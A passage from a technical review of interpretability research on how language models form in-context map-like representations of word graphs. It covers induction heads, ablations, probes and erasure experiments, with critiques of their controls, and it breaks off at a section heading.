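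The components matched that drawing closely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the first two scored 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice. The theorem shows that minimising energy would produce this drawing, but it does not rule out that something else would too.

The sudden change in the accuracy curve also came later on larger grids, following a power law. Park and colleagues compare this with percolation, where adding links one by one between scattered points abruptly joins most of them into one connected piece. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are small and a proper test would need sizes that differ at least a hundredfold.

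### How an induction circuit copies

Transformers have a mechanism for the kind of copying that the baseline was meant to represent. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. It applies, for example, when the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple".

1. When the model processed "bird", a *previous-token head* in an early layer attended to the position just before it and copied information about "apple" into the state at "bird". That state now carries a tag that amounts to "the word before me was apple".
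2. At the new "apple", an induction head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for that tag. Attention works by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier one. Here the key comes from the tag, so the best match is "bird" and not the earlier "apple".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "bird" into the state at the new "apple", which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

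If "house" has also followed "apple", the head can split its attention between the two continuations and make both more likely. The rule works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because the circuit matches whatever is in the prompt. GPT-2 appears to have a second version of the circuit that uses position numbers instead of tags.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must make that token a more likely prediction. They studied 34 models and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. The evidence that these heads drive in-context learning is causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones. They measure in-context learning as how much better a model predicts later tokens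 than earlier ones, which isn't the same as a gain from demonstrations.

Later work partly fills the gap for larger models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that ablating induction heads in models with about 3 billion parameters hurt both few-shot accuracy and the prediction of later tokens, especially in models that reuse or duplicate layers. Heads that carry a summary of the task also mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, cautions that induction becomes more complicated as models gain layers.

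The first step of the circuit shifts the representation, because it adds some information about "apple" to the state at "bird", whether or not an induction head later uses it.

### Removing the heads

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains both the accuracy and the grid. Arditi bases this argument on an ablation experiment with the 4×4 grid and Llama-3.1-8B.

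Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Arditi ranked the heads by two scores, both measured on random sequences of 32 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction score is a head's average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. The previous-token score is a head's average attention from each token to the one just before it. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and ran the model on walks of 1,400 tokens.

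| Heads removed | Accuracy (approximate) | Picture of the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear grid |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Grid still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Grid disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the model was less accurate but kept improving as the walk got longer, whereas without the previous-token heads, its accuracy levelled off.

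This is strong evidence that the model needs these heads for the task. The random heads are a useful comparison, but they could come from any layer, so the experiment doesn't control for depth as Gao and Gao's did. Setting a head's output to zero instead of its average can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to copying. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.30.

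The results also show that the grid is not sufficient for good answers. Removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, even though the grid was still there.

These results don't show that the grid is useless, however. If the grid is a map that the induction heads read, removing those heads would lower accuracy and leave the grid intact, which is what happened. Removing the previous-token heads destroys both the grid and the tags that the induction heads search for, so either loss could explain the drop in accuracy. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change the grid while leaving the heads alone.

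### Neighbour mixing on a line of four words

The more original part of Arditi's reply explains how a previous-token head could produce the grid. Such a head adds some information about the previous word to each word's own state. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences of "bird" should give "bird" plus a blend of all its neighbours. Words that share neighbours will end up with similar averages.

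Four words are enough to show the effect. Put them on a line, A-B-C-D, and give each a vector that has nothing in common with the others:

- A = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- D = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Every pair is equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2, so there is no trace of the line. Now add to each vector the mean of its neighbours' vectors. A has only B as a neighbour, while B has A and C:

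- A = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0)
- C = (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5)
- D = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The squared distances are no longer equal:

| Pair | Steps apart on the line | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B and C-D | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B-C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A-C and B-D | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A-D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The Dirichlet energy, counting each link once, falls from 6 to 2. It would also fall if the words had simply bunched together, so we divide it by the same sum over all six pairs. This normalised energy falls from 6/12 = 0.5 to 2/11 = 0.18. Principal component analysis now places A, B, C and D at 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 on its first component, which accounts for 91% of the variation, so a plot of these vectors would show the line almost perfectly. One round of addition produced this arrangement, although no step was designed to find a map or reduce the energy.

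Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They formed a shapeless cloud before mixing, and the 4×4 grid appeared after a single round. Simply averaging over neighbours thus produces much the same picture as the spectral embedding, so the match with that embedding is weaker evidence for an optimisation process.

Under the mixing idea, each state is a blend of a word and its predecessor, so individual occurrences of "math" should also look different after "plane" than after "egg". This prediction held up in the real model. In a plot of the last 200 positions, the states at "math" formed separate clusters, and those that followed "plane" tended to lie between the centres for "plane" and "math". Averaging therefore hides a good deal of variation, and part of what looks like a new meaning for a word is information about the word just before it.

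Arditi acknowledges that the toy model differs from a real transformer in two ways. In the toy model, words receive exact copies of their neighbours' vectors, while a real head first passes each vector through matrices that keep only a limited number of directions, which could change the information substantially. In a real transformer, many heads and layers then act on the result.

The timing is harder to explain. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. More averaging can't be the whole reason, because the researchers average over a fixed-length window. Once the window is full, one fixed round of mixing should give roughly the same picture at token 300 as at token 1,400.

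### Changing the grid and leaving the heads alone

Park and colleagues had already tested a small intervention on the geometry itself in an appendix. They took the hidden state of the last word in a walk and changed its first two principal components to match the average for another word. Then they checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word on the grid.

On the grid it was in 57% of cases, compared with 17% when they left the state alone and 16% when they used a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. On the ring, the figure was 61% with two components changed, 77% with three and 20% with none. Park and colleagues conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

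Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased three directions from the hidden states. Across ten walks with the same words in the same places, these directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation among the grid pictures. Erasing them reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

Ransome then combined this with removing what the post calls copy heads. These appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since removing the top 32 gave almost the same accuracy, 28%. Also erasing the grid directions lowered it to 20%. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give 18.8% if the walk visited them all equally often, and closer to 20% in practice because the walk spends more time on the well-connected words in the middle. When Ransome removed only the top two heads, the loss again seemed to add to the loss from erasing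 the grid. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute, rather than a by-product.

Both experiments show that the directions in which the grid appears affect the output, but they don't quite show that the model uses those directions as a grid. The directions account for much of the difference between one word and another, so changing them may also change which word later layers treat as the current one. If moving the representation of "apple" to the grid position of "sand" makes an induction head copy what followed "sand", the predictions will shift to the neighbours of "sand" even if the model doesn't use the grid.

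The random directions in Ransome's control are too easy a comparison for the same reason. Erasing three random directions out of 4,096 removes less than a thousandth of a typical vector's squared length. A fairer control would erase three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't line up with the grid.

One of Ransome's other measurements supports neighbour mixing directly. Different walks put the grid in nearly the same directions when the words kept their places, but in almost unrelated directions when the same words were moved to new places. Blends of particular neighbours have to change when the neighbours do, whereas a general-purpose map into which the model slotted words would be more likely to keep the same directions.

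### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of the whole graph by mixing two graphs. They arranged the same 16 words as both a grid and a ring, and alternated between stretches of random walk on each. When the two were mixed equally, the hidden states represented both the grid and the ring at once, in perpendicular directions. They argue that a copying circuit would have blended the two into one indistinct structure.

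That doesn't follow directly, because principal components are always at right angles to one another, so finding two structures in different components guarantees the right angle. Neighbour mixing over a blend of the two graphs might also leave both visible. This would be easy to check with random vectors, but the paper reports no such check. Normalised energy, the paper's own measure of fit, should fall as the states come to match the graph, but it went from 0.785 at a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

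They also did two interventions. In one, activation patching, they used 200 pairs of prompts, each pairing a grid walk with a ring walk that ended on the same word. Copying the last token's state from one run into the other transferred 60% of the preference for the source graph at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. High transfer is nearly guaranteed at late layers, as in the late-layer swaps of Scott and colleagues.

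From layer 26 on, the patch also raised the probability of links that never appeared in the receiving prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying. But the state came from a different prompt, where the walk may well have crossed those links. Ordinary copying in the source run could have put the successor into the state, and the patch would then have carried it over. A cleaner test would use links that appear in neither prompt.

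In the other intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the average difference between grid and ring states and added it to the last token of new ring walks. Adding it once recovered about 9% of the preference for the grid. Adding five times the difference recovered 45%, against about 2% for a random vector of the same length, so the hidden states contain a general signal of which graph the walk comes from. Predictions of specific unseen links were much harder to shift. They conclude that the model combines copying with knowledge of the graph. The signal for the type of graph modestly supports that conclusion, but their evidence that the model knows the layout beyond the links it has seen is weak.

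### Many rounds of mixing

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) gives a fuller theory of how the grid forms. It appeared before Arditi's reply, and Yang and Tanaka had also co-written the original graph-tracing paper. The process it describes resembles neighbour mixing, but with many rounds instead of one, as in a graph convolution, an operation from another kind of neural network that repeatedly averages each point of a graph with its neighbours.

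They assume that attention in each layer is a blend of four patterns. A word attends to earlier occurrences of itself, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words equally, and to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, these four patterns account for over 70% of the attention connections. From this assumption, they prove that the states settle in two ways.

Later in the context, a word's states at different positions become more alike, because each attends to a larger and more representative sample of the text. The bound on the remaining difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the position, so it halves when the context becomes four times as long. This is a plausible explanation for the timing puzzle. A head that attends to all earlier neighbours of a word gets a steadier average as the walk goes on, whereas a previous-token head passes on one neighbour at a time however long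 the text is.

Repeated averaging across the layers strengthens gradual patterns relative to abrupt ones. For example, if the four words in the line, A, B, C and D, have the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the values change gradually from one end to the other. Adding the mean of each word's neighbours to its own value gives 1.5, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.5, so the pattern grows by half. If the values are instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, each word's neighbours have the opposite value, and the same step gives zero for all four words.

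A second round of mixing on the four vectors lowers the normalised energy from 0.18 to about 0.154. Further rounds bring it closer to 0.15 but never below, because eventually only the gradual pattern distinguishes the words, and that pattern has nonzero energy. The unnormalised energy goes back up in the second round, from 2 to 3.5, as the whole pattern grows.

Yang and colleagues explain the measurements in Llama the same way, attributing both the falling energy and the grid to the averaging. Total energy, measured with the states rescaled to a standard size, fell from layer to layer, while the energy in the most gradual patterns rose. They reject the idea that the model is minimising energy, since that would not explain why it does so, or why the energy stays well above zero when zero is easy to reach.

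The theory also implies that a word's original meaning should fade, because most of that meaning changes abruptly between neighbours on an arbitrary grid. The plots for unrelated words fit this prediction, but those for the days of the week fit it less well. The days' usual order changes abruptly between neighbours on the shuffled ring, so it should have faded too, yet it still occupied the first two principal components. Some of the original meaning evidently survives in a network of 32 layers, whereas the proof concerns the limit of infinite text and infinitely many layers. The proof's basic version also leaves out the residual stream, which carries the original word forward.

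As a test, Yang and colleagues made 1% of the steps in the walk jump to a random word. With enough context, the model's continuations contained almost no such jumps. The theory predicts this, but copying would also produce it if the model favored the words that had most often followed the current one.

The account assumes that the model attends to a word's neighbours without explaining how it comes to do so. Induction heads do this because they attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and in a walk that word is always a neighbour. But the grid remained after 32 of these heads were removed, so they can't be its main source. Arditi's results suggest that the previous-token heads are, although removing those also stops the induction heads from finding their targets.

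Most of this evidence comes from random walks on a single graph, where a model can give a valid answer by copying a word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues found that models often fail to use the graph they encode when a task requires more than the next step. Arditi's explanation covers only the grid, and the ring experiments would be harder to explain the same way. Prompts in the ring experiments consist of separate pairs of neighbours, and the last word of one pair need not be a neighbour of the first word of the next. An induction head that copied across such a boundary would often be wrong.

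## Whether the model uses the structure it encodes

A model can score well on a grid walk by copying earlier steps, so a good score doesn't show whether it uses the map in its hidden states. A harder test might be to ask the model which word lies two squares to the right of "apple" when the walk never went straight from one to the other. The model could answer this with a usable map but not by copying a single step.

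A probe can't show whether the model uses a structure either, because what the probe decodes can differ widely from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B into smaller features, then ranked them separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and how strongly they influenced the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

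The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that in two small Llama models, the same directions worked fairly well both for decoding a word's category and for changing the predicted word. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked, but the directions only weakly controlled predictions.

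Lepori and colleagues distinguish *deployable* representations from *inert* ones, which the model encodes but doesn't use. A stricter category, *flexibly deployable*, covers representations that also work in contexts other than the one that produced them. A map of the grid could therefore be deployable for continuing the walk but inert for every other question about the grid.

### One walk in two prompt formats

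Lepori and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OLMo 2 (13B). The inputs were either random walks over grids of 16 or 25 words, or pairs of neighbouring words from lines of the same sizes.

In one format, the walk starts the model's own reply, and the model continues the walk. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, along with a request for the next word. A few formatting tokens separate the end of that walk from the answer.

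For each model and graph, the researchers chose the context length at which the hidden states best matched the graph, then tried 1,000 different assignments of words to positions. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first format but struggled in the second. The hidden states matched the graph about equally well in both formats, with a small difference in favour of the second, whether measured by normalised Dirichlet energy or by the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the graph. Walks of 1,500 words didn't help the models in the second format.

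Induction heads offer a simple explanation. If the walk ends on "apple" and the model must continue immediately, an induction head can copy what followed an earlier "apple". In the second format, the model predicts from a formatting token that never occurred in the walk, so the head has nothing to match unless the model first carries "apple" forward. On this reading, the experiment shows that copying fails in the second format, and the map may have contributed little in either.

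That would fit Lepori and colleagues' conclusion that the representations are "largely inert". But they define inertness by causal role and infer it from poor answers, without intervening on the hidden states. A model could use its map and still answer poorly because it fails at a later step.

### A rule that the walk does not contain

Their second task, *adaptive world modeling*, follows the walk with pairs of words that obey a rule, such as "the second word is two squares below the first". The model then gets a new first word and must supply the second. Most prompts had ten pairs, but those using the two-step rule on a 4×4 grid had six, because only eight pairs are possible there.

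All four open models did badly. Their best results were about 40% on the 4×4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would give 33%.

The two-step rule also has a shortcut. Its eight pairs use each of the 16 words exactly once, so the six pairs in the prompt and the query word account for 13 words and leave three. Guessing among those three also gives 33% accuracy, so 40% is not much better than a model could do without a map.

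When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored over 75% on the 4×4 grid with the same pairs, so the rule itself wasn't the obstacle. Lepori and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the example pairs, and found that the grid was weaker in the pairs, where the model needed it. Performance on the 5×5 grid stayed poor even when the prompt contained three complete tasks with the same words in the same places each time.

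They also tried GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out their reasoning before answering. With walks of 1,500 words, some of these models had moderate success on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognised a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, though the grading was lenient in that they didn't have to put any word in the right place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule concerned positions, improved their answers but didn't make them perfect.

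Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning often worsened its performance, but turning off written reasoning in Flash often improved results, most of all when Flash had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states instead of faulty written reasoning. These models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on a similar task with little or no written reasoning.

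### The same query after other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues produced those newer results while asking whether demonstrations can make the map usable. Their experiment is the closest test of how demonstrations affect a query, because it keeps the query's wording fixed and varies the number of demonstrations before it from 0 to 32.

Each demonstration is a complete solved task, with a walk of 48 to 80 words, some example pairs, a question and its answer. The words are mostly fruits, and their arrangement differs between demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues call each arrangement a *world*. A demonstration from another world can show how the task works, but its pairs don't reveal the answer to the query. Even the "zero-shot" prompt includes a walk and example pairs, because these are part of the query.

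One of their queries comes from a world whose layout one can work out from the walk and the pairs:

```
prune    plum      tomato      ?
pear     berry     cucumber    banana
lemon    lime      cherry      fig
peach    citrus    apple       strawberry
```

The walk never visits the top right corner. The pairs follow the rule "two squares to the right", so "lemon" goes with "cherry" and "berry" with "banana". The task is to find the partner of "pear", which is "cucumber".

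The main experiments used the 4B, 8B and 14B base versions of Qwen3 on five graphs: three rectangular grids, a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up). Demonstrations improved accuracy for every combination of model and graph, with smaller gains as more were added. They also improved accuracy for Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. Demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of other shapes.

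This seems to contradict Lepori and colleagues, who found that extra tasks did not help their models. But they used different models, at most three extra tasks, and the same word positions throughout, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Demonstrations from other worlds also improved results on ARC-AGI puzzles, on choosing the next action on a web page, and on finding legal moves in the board game Othello. ARC-AGI answers were scored by the share of correct squares, because these models rarely solved a whole puzzle. These results cover only the models' answers, and a model that had merely learned the required format might improve in the same way.

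### How much of the gain is elimination

The shortcut of narrowing the answer to three remaining words also works here. In the example, the six pairs use 12 of the 16 words and "pear" is the 13th, which leaves "cucumber", "plum" and the word in the unvisited corner. A model that uses the pattern that no word appears in two pairs can rule out the rest without representing where any word is.

Matsutani and colleagues therefore split accuracy into two parts:

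accuracy = (share of answers among the three remaining words) × (share of those answers that are correct)

Suppose a model at first chooses one of the three candidates half the time, and later does so every time. If it picks among them at random in both cases, its accuracy doubles from 17% to 33%, although it has learned nothing about the graph.

To test how much elimination matters, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's walk, which keeps all the words but destroys the information about which ones are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with a shuffled walk as with the original, so most of their gain can't depend on the query's graph. Across seven models, more demonstrations raised the share of answers that were among the three remaining words. The share of those answers that were correct also rose, and exceeded the one third expected from random guessing. The rise was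 modest in Llama 3.2 3B and substantial in larger models. The researchers conclude that elimination explains a large part of the improvement, but not all of it.

One third is slightly too low a baseline, however, because the correct answer always appeared in the walk but the other two words did not have to. In the example, a model that ignored unseen words would be guessing between only "cucumber" and "plum", and would be right half the time.

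Comparing the original walk with the shuffled one avoids this problem, because both contain the same words. The difference was clearest in the closed models Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra. With written reasoning off or set low, they did clearly better when the walk was intact, which shows that they use its order. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 demonstrations. Outsiders can't inspect these models' hidden states, so the best evidence from answers and all the evidence from hidden states come from different models.

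Even the closed models need not have a complete map, because a few links remembered from the walk and one example pair are enough to find the answer. In the example, the walk goes from "pear" only to "lemon", and the pairs match "lemon" with "cherry". Since "pear" is next to "lemon", its partner should be next to "cherry". Of the remaining words, only "cucumber" appears next to "cherry" in the walk.

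The demonstrations had to be fairly complete to have their full effect. Accuracy dropped substantially without the walks, dropped further when random words replaced the answers in the pairs, and was lowest when only the walks remained.

### A probe for neighbours

Matsutani and colleagues wanted to know whether the improvement came from a better map. For each word, they averaged the hidden states over all its occurrences in the query's walk, which gives one vector h per word. Their probe is a matrix W that turns h into a point z with only two coordinates, or four for the torus:

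z = Wᵀh

It then estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours:

p = σ(β − |z_u − z_v|²)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a threshold that the probe learns along with W. With β = 2, two words at distance 1 get a probability of 0.73, and two words at distance 2 get 0.12. Training thus adjusts W to produce a flat picture of the hidden states in which neighbours lie close together.

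The score is the chance that a random pair of neighbours gets a higher probability than a random pair of words that aren't neighbours. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. For Qwen3 4B on the 4×4 grid, averaged over five repetitions, the results were:

| Layer (of 36) | Score with no demonstrations | Score with 16 | Zero-shot probe applied to 16-shot states | Overlap of probe planes, 0 and 16 | Overlap of probe planes, 16 and 32 |
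|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

Demonstrations didn't make the model's encoding of the graph clearer at the words in the walk. The scores fell slightly and normalised Dirichlet energy stayed about the same, so something else helped the model answer.

### How a map can move and keep its shape

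Demonstrations did change where in the model's states a probe had to read. Matsutani and colleagues' few-shot probes failed on zero-shot states, while their zero-shot probes did less badly on few-shot states. At layer 36, a probe trained without demonstrations scored 0.656 on 16-shot states, compared with 0.740 for a probe trained on 16-shot states and 0.5 for chance.

They also compared the planes that the probes picked out of the full space of hidden states. If Π and Π′ are the matrices that project onto two such subspaces, each with r dimensions, then:

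overlap = tr(ΠΠ′) / r

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical planes and 0 when every direction in one plane is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. At layer 36, the overlap was 0.19 between the zero-shot and 16-shot planes and 0.88 between the 16-shot and 32-shot planes, so noise from training the probe twice doesn't alone explain the low figure.

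At the same time, Matsutani and colleagues found that adding demonstrations changed the distances between all pairs of words little compared with putting other words on the same grid.

A toy case with three words on a line shows how both can be true. Without demonstrations, the words have these states:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0)

With demonstrations, they have these:

(1, −1, 5), (1, 0, 5), (1, 1, 5)

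The distances between the three words are unchanged. But the words now all have the same first coordinate, so a probe that reads only that coordinate can't tell them apart. A new probe can recover the line from the second coordinate.

The average state has gone from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 5). The difference, (0, 0, 5), is the *shot vector* of this toy model. In general:

shot vector = average few-shot state − average zero-shot state

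The averages run over the words of the query's walk and over all the test prompts. Matsutani and colleagues emphasise that the shot vector is nearly perpendicular to the plane of the map. They measure this by comparing its full length with the length of its projection onto the plane:

angle = arccos(|Π × shot vector| / |shot vector|)

But almost any vector would pass this test. Qwen3 4B's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, so a random vector has on average only 2/2,560 of its squared length in a given plane, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. Ransome also used chance as the baseline when comparing the planes of grid maps, since two random planes in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular too.

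The shot vector also can't break the old probe. The probe depends only on differences between words, and adding the same vector to every word doesn't change those differences. In the toy model, the old probe fails because the line has turned from the first coordinate to the second, and the 5 in the third coordinate has no effect. So the evidence for relocation has to come from the cross-probe scores and the overlaps.

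The shot vector is nearly perpendicular to the *task vector*, a hidden state taken from the end of a few-shot prompt. This shows that the two vectors are different, but it isn't surprising because, as before, two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions usually meet within a degree or two of a right angle. Subtracting the zero-shot state from the task vector first would make the comparison more informative, since both vectors would then describe a change.

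### Whether demonstrations caused the move

A low overlap can exaggerate how far the map has moved, because the graph can be decoded from many directions. Even after Matsutani and colleagues removed 20 successive planes at every layer, a new probe still scored 0.70 at layer 20 without demonstrations, down from 0.78. When many planes work almost equally well, a small change in the hidden states can make probe training settle on a different one. That would also explain why the zero-shot probe at layer 20 still scored 0.711 on few-shot states despite an overlap of only 0.34. The comparison of relative positions also comes from layer 20, so it doesn't show that the map kept its shape at layer 36, where it moved most.

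More seriously, Matsutani and colleagues report no control for prompt length. Sixteen demonstrations put between 768 and 1,280 words of random walk in front of the query, not counting the pairs. Ovcharov showed with random text that length alone can produce much of a shift.

Changing the surrounding text can also change a probe's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the text around them. Directions from the same surrounding text had a cosine of 0.9995, even across different tasks. With different surrounding text, the cosine was 0.3749. Squaring that to make it comparable with the overlap above gives 0.14, which is lower than the 0.19 at layer 36. The comparison is only suggestive because the model and the concept were different, but it shows that a drop this large doesn't require the model to have learned a task.

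The high overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations is some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, because going from 16 to 32 adds as much text as going from 0 to 16. Still, adding text where there was none may have a much larger effect than adding more. Part of the shift may also mark which walk a word belongs to. "Lime" has different neighbours in every demonstration, so it would help the model to represent the query's "lime" separately from the earlier ones.

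One could test the first idea with unrelated text of the same length. Demonstrations with random answers would be a finer control, and Matsutani and colleagues already have such prompts from their accuracy experiments. To find out whether the shot vector helps the model answer, one could add it to the zero-shot states and see if accuracy rises.

### Erasing the map

The test of use that they did run removes the map from the hidden states. For each word in the query's walk, they subtract whatever distinguishes it from the average word within the plane of the map:

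new h = h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average state over all the words. If a word has state (3, 1), the average is (1, 1), and the map lies along the first coordinate, the new state is (1, 1). Every word ends up with the same first coordinate, so that coordinate no longer carries any information about position.

One plane is a tiny part of the space, and a probe can still decode the graph without it. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its plane too, and continued for 20 rounds at the output of every layer. If removing these planes makes the correct answer less probable, the model may have been using the encoded graph.

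Their random control subtracts a vector of the same length from each word's state, in a random direction perpendicular to the map. They measured how much each version lowered the log probability of the correct answer, with no demonstrations and with 16.

For Qwen3 4B on the 4×4 grid, the results were:

| | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from erasing the graph | 0.1166 | 0.1061 |
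| Loss from random erasure | 0.2206 | 0.0522 |
| Difference | −0.1040 | +0.0539 |

Erasing the graph lowered the probability by about 11% without demonstrations and 10% with them, while random erasure lowered it by about 20% and 5%, respectively. The change in the difference between the two erasures, called an interaction, is 0.0539 + 0.1040 = 0.158.

Matsutani and colleagues calculated this interaction for three models on five graphs. All 15 values were positive, and 12 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They take this as evidence that demonstrations lead the model to make "greater, though still partial" use of the map.

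In the row above, though, erasing the graph did slightly less damage with demonstrations than without. The interaction is positive only because random erasure did much less damage with demonstrations. Across all 15 cases, random erasure did less damage with demonstrations, while graph erasure did more in only eight. In one of those eight, erasing the graph improved the answer both with and without demonstrations, but by less with them.

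Averaging the five graphs for each model makes the pattern easier to see:

| Model | Change in loss from graph erasure | Change in loss from random erasure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | −0.008 | −0.177 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.047 | −0.098 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.049 | −0.066 | 0.116 |

The average interaction over all 15 cases is 0.112. The change in the random control contributes 0.114, and graph erasure contributes −0.002. Only Qwen3 14B was consistently more vulnerable to graph erasure with demonstrations than without them.

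### Whether greater use follows

There is a reasonable argument for the researchers' interpretation. Random erasure measures how fragile an answer is in general, and demonstrations made the answers much less fragile. If graph erasure did only general damage, demonstrations should have made it less harmful too. On average they didn't, which suggests that the answers came to depend more on the graph specifically.

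This argument assumes that both kinds of erasure do the same amount of general damage. The zero-shot results make that doubtful, because random erasure did more harm than graph erasure in 14 of 15 cases. If graph erasure did as much general damage as random erasure and also removed the map, it should do less harm only by chance or if the map had been making the model's answers worse.

How the control works may explain this. Suppose a word differs from the average by 2 along the map and by only 0.5 along a random direction. Graph erasure subtracts 2, which brings the word to the average. The control must also subtract 2 to match the length, which moves the word from 0.5 above the average to 1.5 below it. The difference between words in that direction therefore remains, reversed and three times as large. The control would then be closer to adding noise than to erasing information, and it could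 push the hidden states into regions they rarely occupy. Demonstrations might simply make the model more robust to such noise.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) had a similar problem with iterative erasure. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, they removed grammatical information from the language model BERT to test whether it needed that information to predict words. Erasing grammatical relations iteratively reduced accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 5%. Random removal did more harm in two of their three cases, so they couldn't attribute the damage to the missing grammar.

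A more precise method, which removes one direction for each grammatical category, reduced accuracy on the same test to 79%, clearly below the 94% after random removal. The iterative method had removed hundreds of directions, far more than the 40 that Matsutani and colleagues remove on most graphs, so their experiment should cause less unintended damage. But the same rule of interpretation applies. With 16 demonstrations, graph erasure did more harm than the control in nine of 15 cases, which is modest evidence that those models use the map. Without demonstrations there was almost no such evidence, but that doesn't prove the models didn't use the map.

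The erasure was also incomplete, so the test could have missed real use of the map. The grid remained decodable from Qwen3 afterwards, and a model that relies on the map could still get it from the remaining directions. *LEACE* (2023) likewise found that grammatical categories remained partly decodable from BERT after 20 rounds of the iterative method. The LEACE method provably removes all linear information about a labelled concept, so applying it to the words' grid positions would be a cleaner test.

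Matsutani and colleagues also give a normalised result for Qwen3 4B on the 4×4 grid. They divide the extra fall in the correct answer's probability under graph erasure, compared with random erasure, by the probability before any intervention. Over five repetitions, the average rose from −0.487 without demonstrations to +1.251 with 16. In each condition the sign was the same in all five repetitions, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of random directions.

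The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit. If the values are fractions, 1.251 means random erasure often made the correct answer more likely, since graph erasure can't remove more than 100% of a probability. If they are percentages, the effect is tiny. Either way, the measure subtracts the same control, so it can't resolve the doubt about what that control does.

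On another task, interventions showed that models do use the structure they encode. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026), models used a few demonstrations to work out which concept a description refers to. Their middle and late layers formed a subspace whose internal structure persisted across different sets of demonstrations, and the models relied on this subspace for their answers.

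### The example pairs

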